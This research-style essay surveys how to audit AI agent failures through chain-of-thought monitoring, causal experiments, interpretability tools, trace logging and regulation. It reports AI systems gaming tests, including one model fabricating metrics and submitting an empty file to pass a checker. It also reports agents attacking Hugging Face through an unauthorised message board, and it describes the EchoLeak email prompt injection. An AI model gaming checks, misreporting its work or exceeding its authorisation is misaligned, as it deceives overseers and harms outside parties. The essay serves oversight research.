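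METR then gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and asked whether the first model had used one. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that relied on a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. It still detected about 99% of clue use when the clue was so simple that the first model didn't need to write about it.

These rates may not carry over to ordinary audits. METR used an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues, which they otherwise tended to ignore. Hard maths problems also call for long derivations, and a missing derivation is probably easier to notice than a slight bias in a decision. False alarms are also a problem when the behaviour is rare. If it occurred in one run in a hundred, a detector with these rates would raise 99 correct alarms and about 376 false ones in 10,000 runs.

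Emmons and colleagues showed in 2025 that sufficiently difficult tasks force models to reveal their reasoning, according to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025).

Supporters also argue that human explanations, like a model's written reasoning, omit some influences on the answer. A decision can depend on more factors than anyone could list, and people aren't aware of all of them, yet we still ask each other for reasons. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* also criticises tests in which researchers rewrite a model's reasoning and check whether the answer follows. Suppose they ask which language people speak in Paris and insert the claim that everyone in France speaks Italian. The test counts a model that still answers "French" as unfaithful, although its answer only contradicts a false claim that the researchers inserted.

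People also leave things out when they explain their decisions, but that doesn't show that a model's omissions are harmless. If a clerk refused returns because of customers' surnames and cited the returns policy each time, the shop would still have reason to worry.

### What readers have found

Models sometimes state outright that they are cheating. Korbak and colleagues cite studies, including one from 2025 by Baker and colleagues, in which models wrote phrases such as "Let's hack" while exploiting flaws in their tests. They take this as evidence that a monitor could catch more by reading the reasoning than by watching actions alone. They also cite Baker and colleagues' warning that training a model on how its reasoning looks may make that reasoning less faithful.

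*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often models explain their cheating. It gave 13 models multi-step jobs, such as searching logs or speeding up a program, that they could do honestly or by a shortcut. The instructions didn't mention monitoring. Software logged the commands and file accesses, and fixed rules flagged the runs that exploited a weakness in the test. A manual check of 50 flagged runs confirmed 47. Cheating rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Among the models with visible reasoning, 72% of the cheating runs contained an explicit rationale for the cheating.

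In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small model and report its performance. It read the script that would check its work, which checked only for three numbers and a model file. It then made up plausible numbers and submitted them with an empty file, and the submission passed the automated check. In its reasoning, the model described this as prioritising a valid submission when time was short. A reader who knew the task would have seen the problem at once, even though the reasoning contained no admission of guilt to scan for.

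Thaman notes that a monitor that reads only the reasoning would miss the 28% of cheating runs without a stated rationale. The study found those runs by applying its own rules to the logs, which is a good reason to check both the reasoning and the logs. Treating the 72% of cheating runs that did state a rationale as a detection rate would also require counting false alarms in honest runs.

The share was lower in *BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Two model judges agreed that 681 runs involved cheating. In 404 of these (59.3%), the agent identified the shortcut or questioned whether the method was valid in its own prose. In 291 of those 404, it presented the shortcut as a successful strategy.

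### Five conditions for relying on it

In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) set out five conditions that must hold for monitoring a model's written reasoning to work, and propose that developers publish evidence on each.

| Condition | How it can fail | Proposed evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The text exists, and complex reasoning requires it | The model reasons in its activations instead | Access for qualified outsiders to the raw text and details of the model's design |
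| People can read it | The language drifts into a compressed shorthand | Average legibility score, from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow) |
| It is faithful | The text justifies an answer already reached, doesn't match the computation it supports, or hides a code in its wording | A set of tests that covers all three failures |
| A monitor catches harmful behaviour | The monitor is too weak, or the text misleads it | Share of harmful behaviour that the monitor misses |
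| The text adds to what actions show | The text is too poor to help, or actions alone are enough | Detection rates with actions only, text only and both |

Models may already be growing less dependent on written reasoning for complex problems, since OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra can complete many more tasks without it than earlier models could.

Researchers need several tests of faithfulness because each one misses something. They can check whether the written reasoning mentions a factor known to have changed the answer, which may expose a justification written after the fact. They can alter the reasoning and see whether performance drops as expected. They can also look for a hidden code by rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning. If the model then does worse, the original wording carried information that a reader couldn't see.

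Davies and Bearman treat the conditions as a chain in which, if one fails, the later ones no longer matter. That seems too strict for faithfulness. In METR's experiment the models often failed to acknowledge the clue, yet the detector still caught nearly every case. An auditor needs text that reveals the behaviour in question, and text with omissions or even inventions can do that.

### Who gets to read the text

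Companies that rent a model from Anthropic or OpenAI can't check most of this, because they see at most a summary of the reasoning. Davies and Bearman give two reasons for withholding the full text. Competitors could use it to train their own models, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Korbak and colleagues add that publishing the full text could put developers under pressure to train the reasoning to look safe, and it might then reveal less. They don't recommend for or against publishing it.

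Some outside evaluators get access to raw reasoning. Davies and Bearman report that developers in a METR pilot assessment shared it under agreed terms, and that Google DeepMind says it may grant such access for specific purposes. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) used about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning to study why OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face. OpenAI allowed only thirty verbatim snippets, citing intellectual property. These arrangements don't help a shop that has received a complaint from a customer.

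### Reading the refused return

The shop's agent can compare 40 days with 30 without writing out its reasoning, but it would probably include the figures anyway. The trace already shows that the search retrieved last year's policy, and the written reasoning would add that the agent had apparently applied that policy's 30-day limit. This would be most useful if the standing instructions also mentioned 30 days, because the limit could then have come from either source. If the reasoning cited the retrieved document, the engineer could start there, but would still have to correct the document and rerun the request to find out whether it had affected the answer.

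The method would work better on a more complicated return. Suppose the customer had exchanged the item once, the exchange restarted the return period, and a holiday rule extended it by two weeks. The agent would have to find the exchange date, work out the new deadline, apply the extension and compare the result with today's date. Each step depends on the one before, so writing the steps down would help the agent more, and a reader could then see whether it had mistakenly counted from the original purchase date.

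If the shop rents its model, though, it might never see those steps. It might see only a summary, such as that the return was "outside the permitted period", without the date the agent counted from. With an open-weight model, the shop could read the full text, but it would have to run the model itself or pay someone else to do so.

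## The case for testing causes by experiment

Even if the shop could read all of its agent's reasoning, it would be reading text that the model generated in the same way as the refusal. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that such text is not sufficient evidence of its own accuracy. To find out whether a stated reason produced an answer, someone has to change the reason and see whether the answer changes.

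### Why a plausible explanation is not enough

Barez and colleagues set three conditions for faithful reasoning. The steps must be sound by the standards of the field, such as logic or law, the answer must depend on those steps, and the text must include all the relevant causes, although it needn't describe every internal operation. The last two conditions matter more for debugging. The first seems out of place there, because an exact account of how a model misapplied a rule would fail it, even though that account would be very useful to an engineer.

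An explanation that misstates the cause of an error can mislead the people trying to fix it. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign. If the written reasoning is "no obstacles ahead", the engineers may debug the wrong fault.

They expect such mismatches because a forward pass carries out many operations in parallel, while text presents one step after another. To find the square root of 144, a model might at the same time recall that 12 × 12 is 144, apply a procedure for square roots and match the question to similar ones from its training. A sentence about one of these routes leaves out the others. Models also correct errors without showing the correction in the text. In one example, a model writes that the longest side of a right triangle is 16 instead of 13, then uses 13 a few lines later and gets the right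 perimeter. A reader who followed the written steps literally would get a different perimeter.

Many researchers nevertheless treat a model's chain of thought as showing how the model works. Barez and colleagues estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought did so, including 16 of 42 on medical AI and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems.

Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a common test of faithfulness, which plants a hint in the prompt, counts incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A written account has to leave out some of a computation that runs in parallel. Much of the reasoning that failed this test passed others, and in some models more than half of it did. Barez and colleagues themselves accept that the written reasoning may be part of the computation on complex tasks, and they would keep using it to communicate with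 people. They disagree with Korbak and colleagues mostly about how much checking the text needs before anyone relies on it.

Recent models may need more testing by experiment. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI found a substantial decrease in monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, and that Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than past models, though its reasoning remained legible.

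### Changing the written reasoning

In the simplest experiments, researchers keep the question the same and edit the model's reasoning. Lanham and colleagues published an early set of these experiments in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). Suppose a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm. It writes that the squares of these sides add up to 169, so the third side is 13 cm and the perimeter is 30 cm.

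In a truncation test, a researcher cuts off the reasoning after a given line and makes the model answer, then repeats this for every line. If the model already answers 30 with no reasoning, it didn't need the text to reach that answer. If it answers 30 only once the text has reached 13, it probably needed that step. Truncation can detect an answer that was settled before the reasoning began, but a model that can reach the answer without the reasoning may still use it when it is available.

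To insert a mistake, the researcher changes 13 to 16, deletes everything after it and lets the model continue. An answer of 33 would show that the model took the figure from the text. An answer of 30 is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the figure or corrected it. The continuation sometimes shows which happened, but the model can also correct the figure without mentioning it.

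Paraphrasing the reasoning steps can expose a code hidden in their wording. But if the answer stays the same, that doesn't show that the model used the steps' meaning, because the answer would also stay the same if the steps had no effect on it.

Replacing a model's reasoning with dots normally removes its benefit, but Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Pfau and colleagues in which suitably trained models used such meaningless tokens to solve problems they had previously failed. They also cite a study in which models trained on random or corrupted steps did about as well as models trained on correct ones. So if a model answers better when it writes out its reasoning, that does not prove that the meaning of the sentences caused the improvement.

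These tests all need a control, since sampling alone can change an answer. The researcher should run the model on the intact text as many times as on the edited text and compare how often each answer appears.

If a model gives the same answer after someone edits its reasoning, that is only weak evidence that it didn't rely on the edited step. Barez and colleagues describe a test in which someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12" and the model still answers 12. They conclude that it wasn't relying on that step. But their own account of parallel routes suggests that the model may have used the step while it was there and a backup route once it was gone, which researchers call the Hydra effect. A changed answer is more informative, although an edit can also produce text so unlike the model's own that this alone makes its behaviour unreliable.

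This ambiguity may help explain why results on model size conflict. Barez and colleagues cite Lanham and colleagues as evidence that larger models give less faithful explanations, and a 2025 study by Siegel and colleagues as evidence that larger models can give more faithful ones when answering ordinary questions. A more capable model can presumably solve more problems without its written reasoning, so cutting that reasoning would change fewer answers whether or not the model normally used it.

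Barez and colleagues also suggest training a second model, a verifier, to recognise reasoning that had no effect on the answer. Its training examples would pair the reasoning a model used with plausible text that played no part in the answer. They concede that such verifiers struggle with unfamiliar patterns of reasoning. Editing the text also cannot test a cause that the text never mentions.

### Changing the model's activations

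To find causes that the text leaves out, researchers can intervene in the computation itself. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a way to work out what to change:

1. **Find the features.** A single artificial neuron often responds to many unrelated things. The researchers train a second network to approximate the neurons' output with features, which are active less often and tend to match a concept that a person can name, such as Texas. For Claude 3.5 Haiku they used up to 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical token. People label a feature by reading passages in which it is active.
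2. **Build a replacement model.** The features take the place of the neurons. For the prompt under study, the researchers add back whatever the features fail to reproduce, so that the output matches the original exactly.
3. **Draw an attribution graph.** The graph traces how active features contributed to one output token. Its arrows have a strength of A = a · w, where a is how active the earlier feature is and w is how strongly it acts on the later one. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input. An algorithm then removes the least important parts, typically nine-tenths of the points in the graph, at the cost of about 20% of the behaviour it explains.
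4. **Intervene in the original model.** The researchers suppress or exchange features and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

Without the last step, the graph is only a hypothesis. It describes the replacement model, which can produce the same output by different means.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The graph suggested that features for Dallas had activated features for Texas, which contributed to the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so no one could have tested this step by editing the text.

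### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. They found two parallel paths, one that approximates the sum and one that deals with the last digits. In the first, features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. In the second, the 6 and the 9 activate a feature that works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and this leads to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

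When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph for this longer conversation contained the same features as before, not the method it had described. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of adding during training.

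An experiment in a different setting supports this account. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, which matches the last digit of 9 + 9.

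Barez and colleagues count the addition case as evidence against chain of thought, but it is weaker evidence than it appears, because the model wrote its explanation after it had answered and could do the sum in a single forward pass. A long derivation written before the answer may play a different role. The same methods can also produce evidence in favour of written reasoning. When the model worked out the square root of 0.64 in writing, Anthropic found features for an intermediate step, the square root of 64.

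### Turning activations into words

Labelling features and grouping them by hand is slow, so researchers have also tried to translate activations directly. The logit lens converts a middle layer's activations into token scores as if they came from the last layer. This works fairly well for late layers but less well for earlier ones, which represent information differently. The tuned lens trains a separate conversion for each layer to match the model's final output, but it tends to show the final answer rather than the steps before it.

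Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens in July. It uses the average effect that a small change in one layer has on the last layer:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

word scores = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ · h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ is the activations at layer ℓ, and h_final is those at the last layer. The researchers average over many positions in 1,000 prompts, counting effects on the current token and on later ones. Norm rescales the result, W converts it into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-ranked tokens are those that the activations make the model more likely to produce, now or later.

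For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens produced the word "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider pattern in the activations with the ant pattern, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, swapping the unstated step for a random alternative of the same kind produced the answer that matched the alternative 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

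If the pattern for "spider" already contained some of the pattern for "8", these swaps might have changed the answer directly. The researchers compared swapping the animal with swapping the answer and found that the animal swap took effect about 17% earlier in the layers. This suggests that the model identified the animal first and then used it to find the number of legs.

Another experiment shows why auditors can't rely only on the words the lens produces. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and other languages and replaced its pattern for the passage's language with the pattern for a different one. When they replaced Spanish with French and asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens had produced the language's name about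 equally often in both tasks, even though only the question about the author depended on the pattern.

The lens can also miss information that the model uses. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke them in roughly the right place, even though the lens showed no numbers. Numbers appeared when the researchers asked how many characters a line contained, and changing those numbers changed the model's answer. These two experiments used only eight and eleven passages, but they show that a suspicious word may be irrelevant, and that a word's absence is weak evidence that the model isn't using the information.

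In a broader test, the researchers made the same swap in prompts that asked for different facts, such as a country's capital, language or continent. The swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked worst on number words, so it may be less useful for investigating a 30-day limit. The basic lens also finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results are mostly noise in the first third of the model.

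Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gathers responses from invited experts, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, whose theory of consciousness inspired the work. Their comments are useful but can't replace replication by other teams. The researchers have put results for some open-weight models online, which should make replication easier.

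### What these methods cost and leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from attribution graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are the successes. In their studies of unfaithful reasoning, they also started with a clear idea of what they might find, which an auditor facing an unexplained failure may not have.

Much of the computation remains outside the graph. Ameisen and colleagues report a reconstruction error of 21.7% for the largest set of features they trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They also tested a replacement model for a smaller research model, without adding back what the features had missed. On a set of prompts that the original model had got right with less than 80% confidence, the replacement chose the same next token half the time. Changes to the two models had similar effects one layer later, but the effects differed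 more with each further layer.

The method also doesn't explain attention, the part of a transformer that moves information from one token's position to another. The graphs take attention's behaviour as given, so they can trace what information it moved, but not why it moved that information instead of something else. If the shop's instructions gave 60 days and the retrieved policy gave 30, the engineer might want to know why attention moved one number rather than the other.

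A graph explains only one output token. A short prompt already takes an expert hours to analyse, and an agent's long run would take vastly more. Before making any graphs, someone also has to train the network that finds the features, which is expensive. A company that rents its model can't do any of this work.

### Rerunning the refused return

A team that rents its model may be unable to see or edit the model's full reasoning. It could ask the model to reason in its visible reply and experiment on that, but this text might differ from the hidden reasoning. Supporters of experiments can reply that the team still controls the model's input. The team can change an instruction, a document or a date and count how often the answer changes.

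Suppose the engineer takes everything the model received just before it compared 40 days with 30: the standing instructions, the customer's request, the order and last year's policy. She switches off the tools that issue refunds and contact customers, then sends the model this input 20 times. It refuses the request 19 times. She then replaces last year's policy with the current one, changes nothing else and runs it another 20 times, and the model refuses once. The drop in refusals is strong evidence that the old policy caused them. (The case and its figures are invented.)

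The two documents may differ in more than the return period, so she should also edit the old policy. If she changes only its phone number, the refusals should continue. If she changes only the return period, the model should refuse a 40-day-old order when the limit is 35 or 39 days and approve it when the limit is 41 or 45. A switch between 39 and 41 would support the agent's written reason that the order was older than the policy allowed. If the refusals continued at every limit, that reason would be a poor guide to the cause. People can use written reasoning to choose which experiment to run even if they don't trust it as an explanation.

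If the standing instructions also contain the old limit, the engineer needs to test every combination:

| Limit in the instructions | Limit in the retrieved policy | Refusals in 20 runs (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 days | 20 |
| 30 days | 60 days | 17 |
| 60 days | 30 days | 18 |
| 60 days | 60 days | 1 |

Either outdated limit alone is enough to produce most of the refusals, so she has to correct both. The Hydra effect creates the same difficulty inside a model, but here she can see both sources and change them together.

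Reruns can't show how the model combined its inputs, and they test only the causes someone has thought of. If the model also treated customers differently according to their surnames, the engineer wouldn't find out until she varied the surnames. Each additional possible cause doubles the number of combinations, so testing six would take 1,280 calls at 20 runs per combination. In a run of 200 steps, she would first have to choose which step to change, and that change might alter every later step.

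She also needs the exact input. If the shop has since deleted last year's policy and the trace recorded only the file's name, she cannot recreate the refusal she is trying to explain.

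## What to record so that a failed run can be reconstructed

The engineer will have the text of last year's policy only if someone saved it before anything went wrong. The shop has to save the text for every return, because it can't know which refusals will lead to complaints.

Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a vulnerability that researchers found in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, to show how an incomplete record makes a failure hard to explain. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. Outsiders could tell from the public advisories that Copilot's filters had blocked neither the email nor the leak, but they couldn't tell why the model followed the instructions. It may have treated them as a request from the user, or it may have classified them as malicious and followed them anyway. To find out, investigators would need the email as the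 model received it, the intermediate prompts, the written reasoning and the outputs. They would also need the change log for Copilot's defences to judge Microsoft's repair.

### A tree of timed steps

A trace consists of spans. Each span records one operation, such as a model call or a document search, with a name, a start time, an end time and a set of fields. It also records its own identifier and that of its parent, the operation that started it, which links the spans into a tree. The whole run is the root, the model calls and tool calls branch off it, and a tool call that queries two databases has two branches of its own. All the spans share a trace identifier, so software can assemble the tree even if the operations ran on different computers.

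The times show whether a search finished before the model answered, or whether a tool stalled for 30 seconds and then returned nothing. The tree shows which operation started which, but the important information in an agent's run usually passes between operations that did not start each other. The result of a search becomes part of the next model call's prompt, and only the recorded prompt shows that.

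| What to record | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact prompt | Software assembles it from instructions, earlier messages and documents, so the template alone doesn't show what the model received |
| Model version | The provider may later put a different model behind the same name |
| Sampling settings and any random seed | They affect how much the answer should vary between runs |
| Retrieved documents, with version and text | A file can change while its name stays the same |
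| Tool calls, with arguments, results and errors | They show what the agent asked for and what came back |
| Written reasoning, marked as raw or summarised | It may suggest which cause to test first |
| User feedback | It may be the only sign that the run failed |

A tool's output and the text that reaches the model can differ, so both belong in the record. Ezell and colleagues describe a coding agent that fails to correct a bug because the software around the model doesn't pass on all the error messages. A log of only the tool's output would contain every message, so the model would appear to have ignored messages it never received.

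Errors returned by tools are as important to record as results. In another example from Ezell and colleagues, a customer support agent usually looks up a customer's past orders before giving advice, but the order system limits how often the agent can query it. When the agent reaches the limit, it gives generic advice. If the log keeps only successful calls, the bad advice looks like poor judgement by the model. Ezell and colleagues would also record a tool's state, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before, during and after the agent uses it.

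Feedback usually arrives after the run, sometimes days later and through another department, so it needs to include the trace identifier for the team to match it to the run. According to Ezell and colleagues, OpenAI can find the logs behind a complaint if the user includes the conversation's identifier.

Explaining some failures requires a record of what changed between model versions, which even a complete trace of one run doesn't contain. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model overly flattering. The company later wrote that several training changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination.

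### The refused return as a trace

Here is the refused return as a trace, shortened and with invented details:

| Span | Seconds | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Handle return request (root) | 0.0–7.1 | Customer's message; version 14 of the standing instructions |
| 1.1 Model call | 0.1–1.3 | Requests the order |
| 1.2 Tool: find order | 1.3–1.5 | Result: bought 40 days ago |
| 1.3 Model call | 1.5–2.6 | Requests a search for "return policy" |
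| 1.4 Tool: search documents | 2.6–3.0 | File: returns-policy; **version: last year's, replaced on 1 January**; text: "within 30 days" |
| 1.5 Model call | 3.0–7.0 | Prompt includes the text from 1.4; output: refusal |
| Feedback, two days later | | "Your website says 60 days." |

The version field in span 1.4, in bold, shows that the agent used an outdated policy. Without it, an auditor would see only that the agent looked up the policy, found a limit of 30 days and applied it correctly. The file name wouldn't reveal the error, because the current policy has the same one.

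The shop can fill in "replaced on 1 January" only if its document store records when files are replaced. If it doesn't, the trace could include a fingerprint of the file (a short code computed from its contents), which the engineer could compare with the current version's fingerprint. If they differ, she would need to look at both texts, so the shop needs to keep the old one.

Span 1.5 shows that the outdated text reached the model. The full prompt in that span would also show whether the standing instructions mentioned 30 days. The engineer needs that exact prompt as the input for her experiments.

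### OpenTelemetry's conventions

The open-source project OpenTelemetry tries to standardise the names of these fields so that auditors don't need a different tool for each company. Its software collects measurements, logs and traces from programs of all kinds, and its "semantic conventions" are agreed names for what the software records. In May 2026, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts the project, declared it ready for widespread production use (CNCF, *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation*, 2026).

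The conventions for generative AI are less mature. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to a model. It recommends naming each span after the operation and requested model, so a chat request to a model called example-1 would appear as "chat example-1". OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers agents, with fields that include an agent's name, identifier and description. Both documents have the status "Development", so names and definitions can still change.

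In June 2026 the project moved these conventions to their own repository, where they can develop at their own pace. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article for the software vendor TrueFoundry, that they had no official release as of 21 August. They were still not stable on 8 October, according to Fngi (2026) in *Day 29｜展望：OpenTelemetry GenAI 語意慣例的下一步與生態系演進*, a security blogger's post. Fngi warns that different software libraries may use different names for the same thing, so a dashboard that filters by one name can lose part of its data after an update without showing an error. Fngi suggests converting all names to one scheme before storage and checking regularly that the expected share of runs still appears.

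Adding the conventions to existing software is also laborious. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (November 2026) describes a trial in which agents do much of this work. The agents inspect a framework for building AI applications, propose a plan and write the code. Engineers review the plan and the code, and a program called Weaver checks the resulting data against the conventions.

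A shop that adopts the conventions may still not record the evidence it needs. An older version, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI events*, lets software capture a model's inputs and outputs only if the application has enabled this, partly because of privacy and the volume of data. With that setting off, the shop could have a tree of names and times for the refused return but no record of the 30-day policy.

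### Replaying a run or running it again

An engineer can replay a recorded run or run it again live. In a replay, software answers each of the agent's tool requests with the stored result. In a live rerun, the agent searches the real documents and queries the real order system again.

Suppose the shop deletes the old policy on Monday and the engineer investigates on Tuesday. If she reruns the agent live, it finds the current policy and approves the return. She learns little about Friday's refusal, because deleting the old policy may have fixed the problem or the agent may have refused by chance. In a replay, the model receives the old policy again, so she can still test whether that policy caused the refusal.

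She can't confirm that the repair works with a replay, though, because a second copy of the old policy might be in another folder, where only a live search would find it. She should use replays to find the cause, then check the repair with live reruns that have refunds and customer messages switched off.

If the model makes a search during a replay that it didn't make in the original run, such as "holiday returns", there is no stored result to give it. The software can stop and report the difference, or run the search live and mark that span as live. It shouldn't return the closest stored result, because the model would then be reasoning from the answer to a different question.

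A stricter kind of replay also takes the model's outputs from storage. No model runs, so the replay takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time. It can test the code around the model, for example whether a filter cut the date off the policy, but not the model's own behaviour.

### Privacy, redaction and retention

A record detailed enough to reconstruct a run also contains whatever the customer typed, which may include an address or an illness. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers keep complete logs for investigators but include only redacted logs or the non-sensitive parts in incident reports.

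The shop could do much the same internally. Most staff would see traces in which codes replace names and addresses, while a few people could open the encrypted originals. Each customer should keep the same code across traces, so that a reader can tell whether three complaints came from one person. The software should remove passwords and card numbers from tool calls before it stores anything, because hardly any audit will need them.

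Redacting personal data from a trace can also remove the cause of the failure. If the agent treated customers differently according to their surnames, nobody could discover this from traces with the surnames masked.

Companies that rent a model shouldn't count on the provider to keep the records they need to reconstruct a failed run. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some companies agreements to store nothing by default. If a shop allows returns for 60 days, a shopper could easily complain after the provider had deleted its 30-day record.

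Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending that period if an investigation is needed. They would keep logs longer where failures are more likely or more serious, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions or can make purchases. The shop might keep full traces for six months, then delete the customers' text but keep the document versions, settings and outcomes. It would keep the full trace for any open complaint until the complaint was settled.

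### Making changes to the record visible

If the customer took the shop to court, the shop's own log would be weak evidence if an employee could have edited it. Tamper-evident storage doesn't prevent edits, but it makes them detectable. One common method is a hash chain. A hash function H turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing even one character of the text gives a completely different result. For each record r_i, the software computes

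h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ H(r_i))

where ‖ means joining two pieces of text. Each h depends on all the records before it. If someone changes record 3 out of 1,000, every value from h_3 to h_1000 no longer matches.

A person who controls the whole log could recompute all of these values, so the shop has to deposit the latest value regularly with someone it doesn't control, such as an outside timestamping service. Anyone can then check the log against the deposited value, although records added since the last deposit remain unprotected.

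The chain contains only the fingerprint of each record, so the shop can delete a customer's text and keep the chain intact. An outsider could still recover a short entry, such as a phone number, by guessing it, computing its fingerprint and looking for a match. The shop can prevent this by adding a random string to each record before hashing and deleting the string together with the record.

A hash chain also can't show that a record was true when the software wrote it, because a false entry gets a valid fingerprint. If an agent can run its own commands, the recording software should therefore run somewhere the agent can't reach.

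### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The high-risk category includes many uses in recruitment, education and credit scoring. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring once the system is in use.

Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or market it under their own name, to keep these logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 places a similar duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system, and also requires human oversight. Both logging duties cover only logs that the provider or deployer controls.

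These duties don't apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in the National Law Review. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

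The shop's returns agent would probably not count as high-risk, but an agent of the same design that screened job applicants would. Even for high-risk systems, Article 12 describes what the logs are for and mostly doesn't specify which fields to record. It does set a minimum for remote biometric identification, including the times of each use and the people who verified the result. A company could keep event logs for six months and still lack the document version needed to explain a refusal.

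### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An inquiry published in August by METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, shows how much outside investigators can learn from a large record. According to METR, two of its staff members and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI. Besides the roughly 1,300 traces, they had a copy of a message board on which the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files without permission. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

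The investigators first had to find out how much was missing. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 traces, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to match each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen concerned the attack, and METR could identify who wrote only three of them. OpenAI searched in more detail and identified the writers of six. From a larger check, the company estimated that the traces contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

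OpenAI then provided 1,196 traces that it had selected with a simple search for use of the board. When METR repeated the test with 100 new messages, it found the exact action behind 93 of them and probably identified the agent behind six more. It concluded that it now had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Any auditor with two independent records can run the same check with little effort. The shop, for example, could draw 100 refusal emails at random and count how many have a trace.

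The investigators couldn't read all of this themselves, because many of the traces ran to millions of tokens and a person would need about 50 hours to read a million tokens of English. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol go through the full set twelve times, each time looking for one kind of behaviour, such as helping other agents or deceiving people. For each relevant entry, the model wrote an explanation and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Other agents based on the same model then read the highest-rated entries and some random ones, and wrote up their conclusions. The investigators read many messages and selected passages from the traces, mostly ones the agents had picked out. The analysis used about $400,000 of computing credit, which OpenAI provided free.

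The raw reasoning changed the account of why the attack happened. Early reports assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers to the test, and investigators with only a log of network traffic would have had little reason to question this. METR had a model examine 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and the model classed about 60% as mainly wanting to understand how the test was scored and about 30% as mainly looking for solutions or other agents' runs. METR didn't have time to check these labels closely and thought the two motives were often hard to separate, so the exact split is uncertain.

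One basic field was missing. The traces had approximate start and end times, but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them within the time and computing power available. METR estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the real time, for example in a reply from a website. It spread the messages between two such moments evenly:

t_k = t_a + (k / n) · (t_b − t_a)

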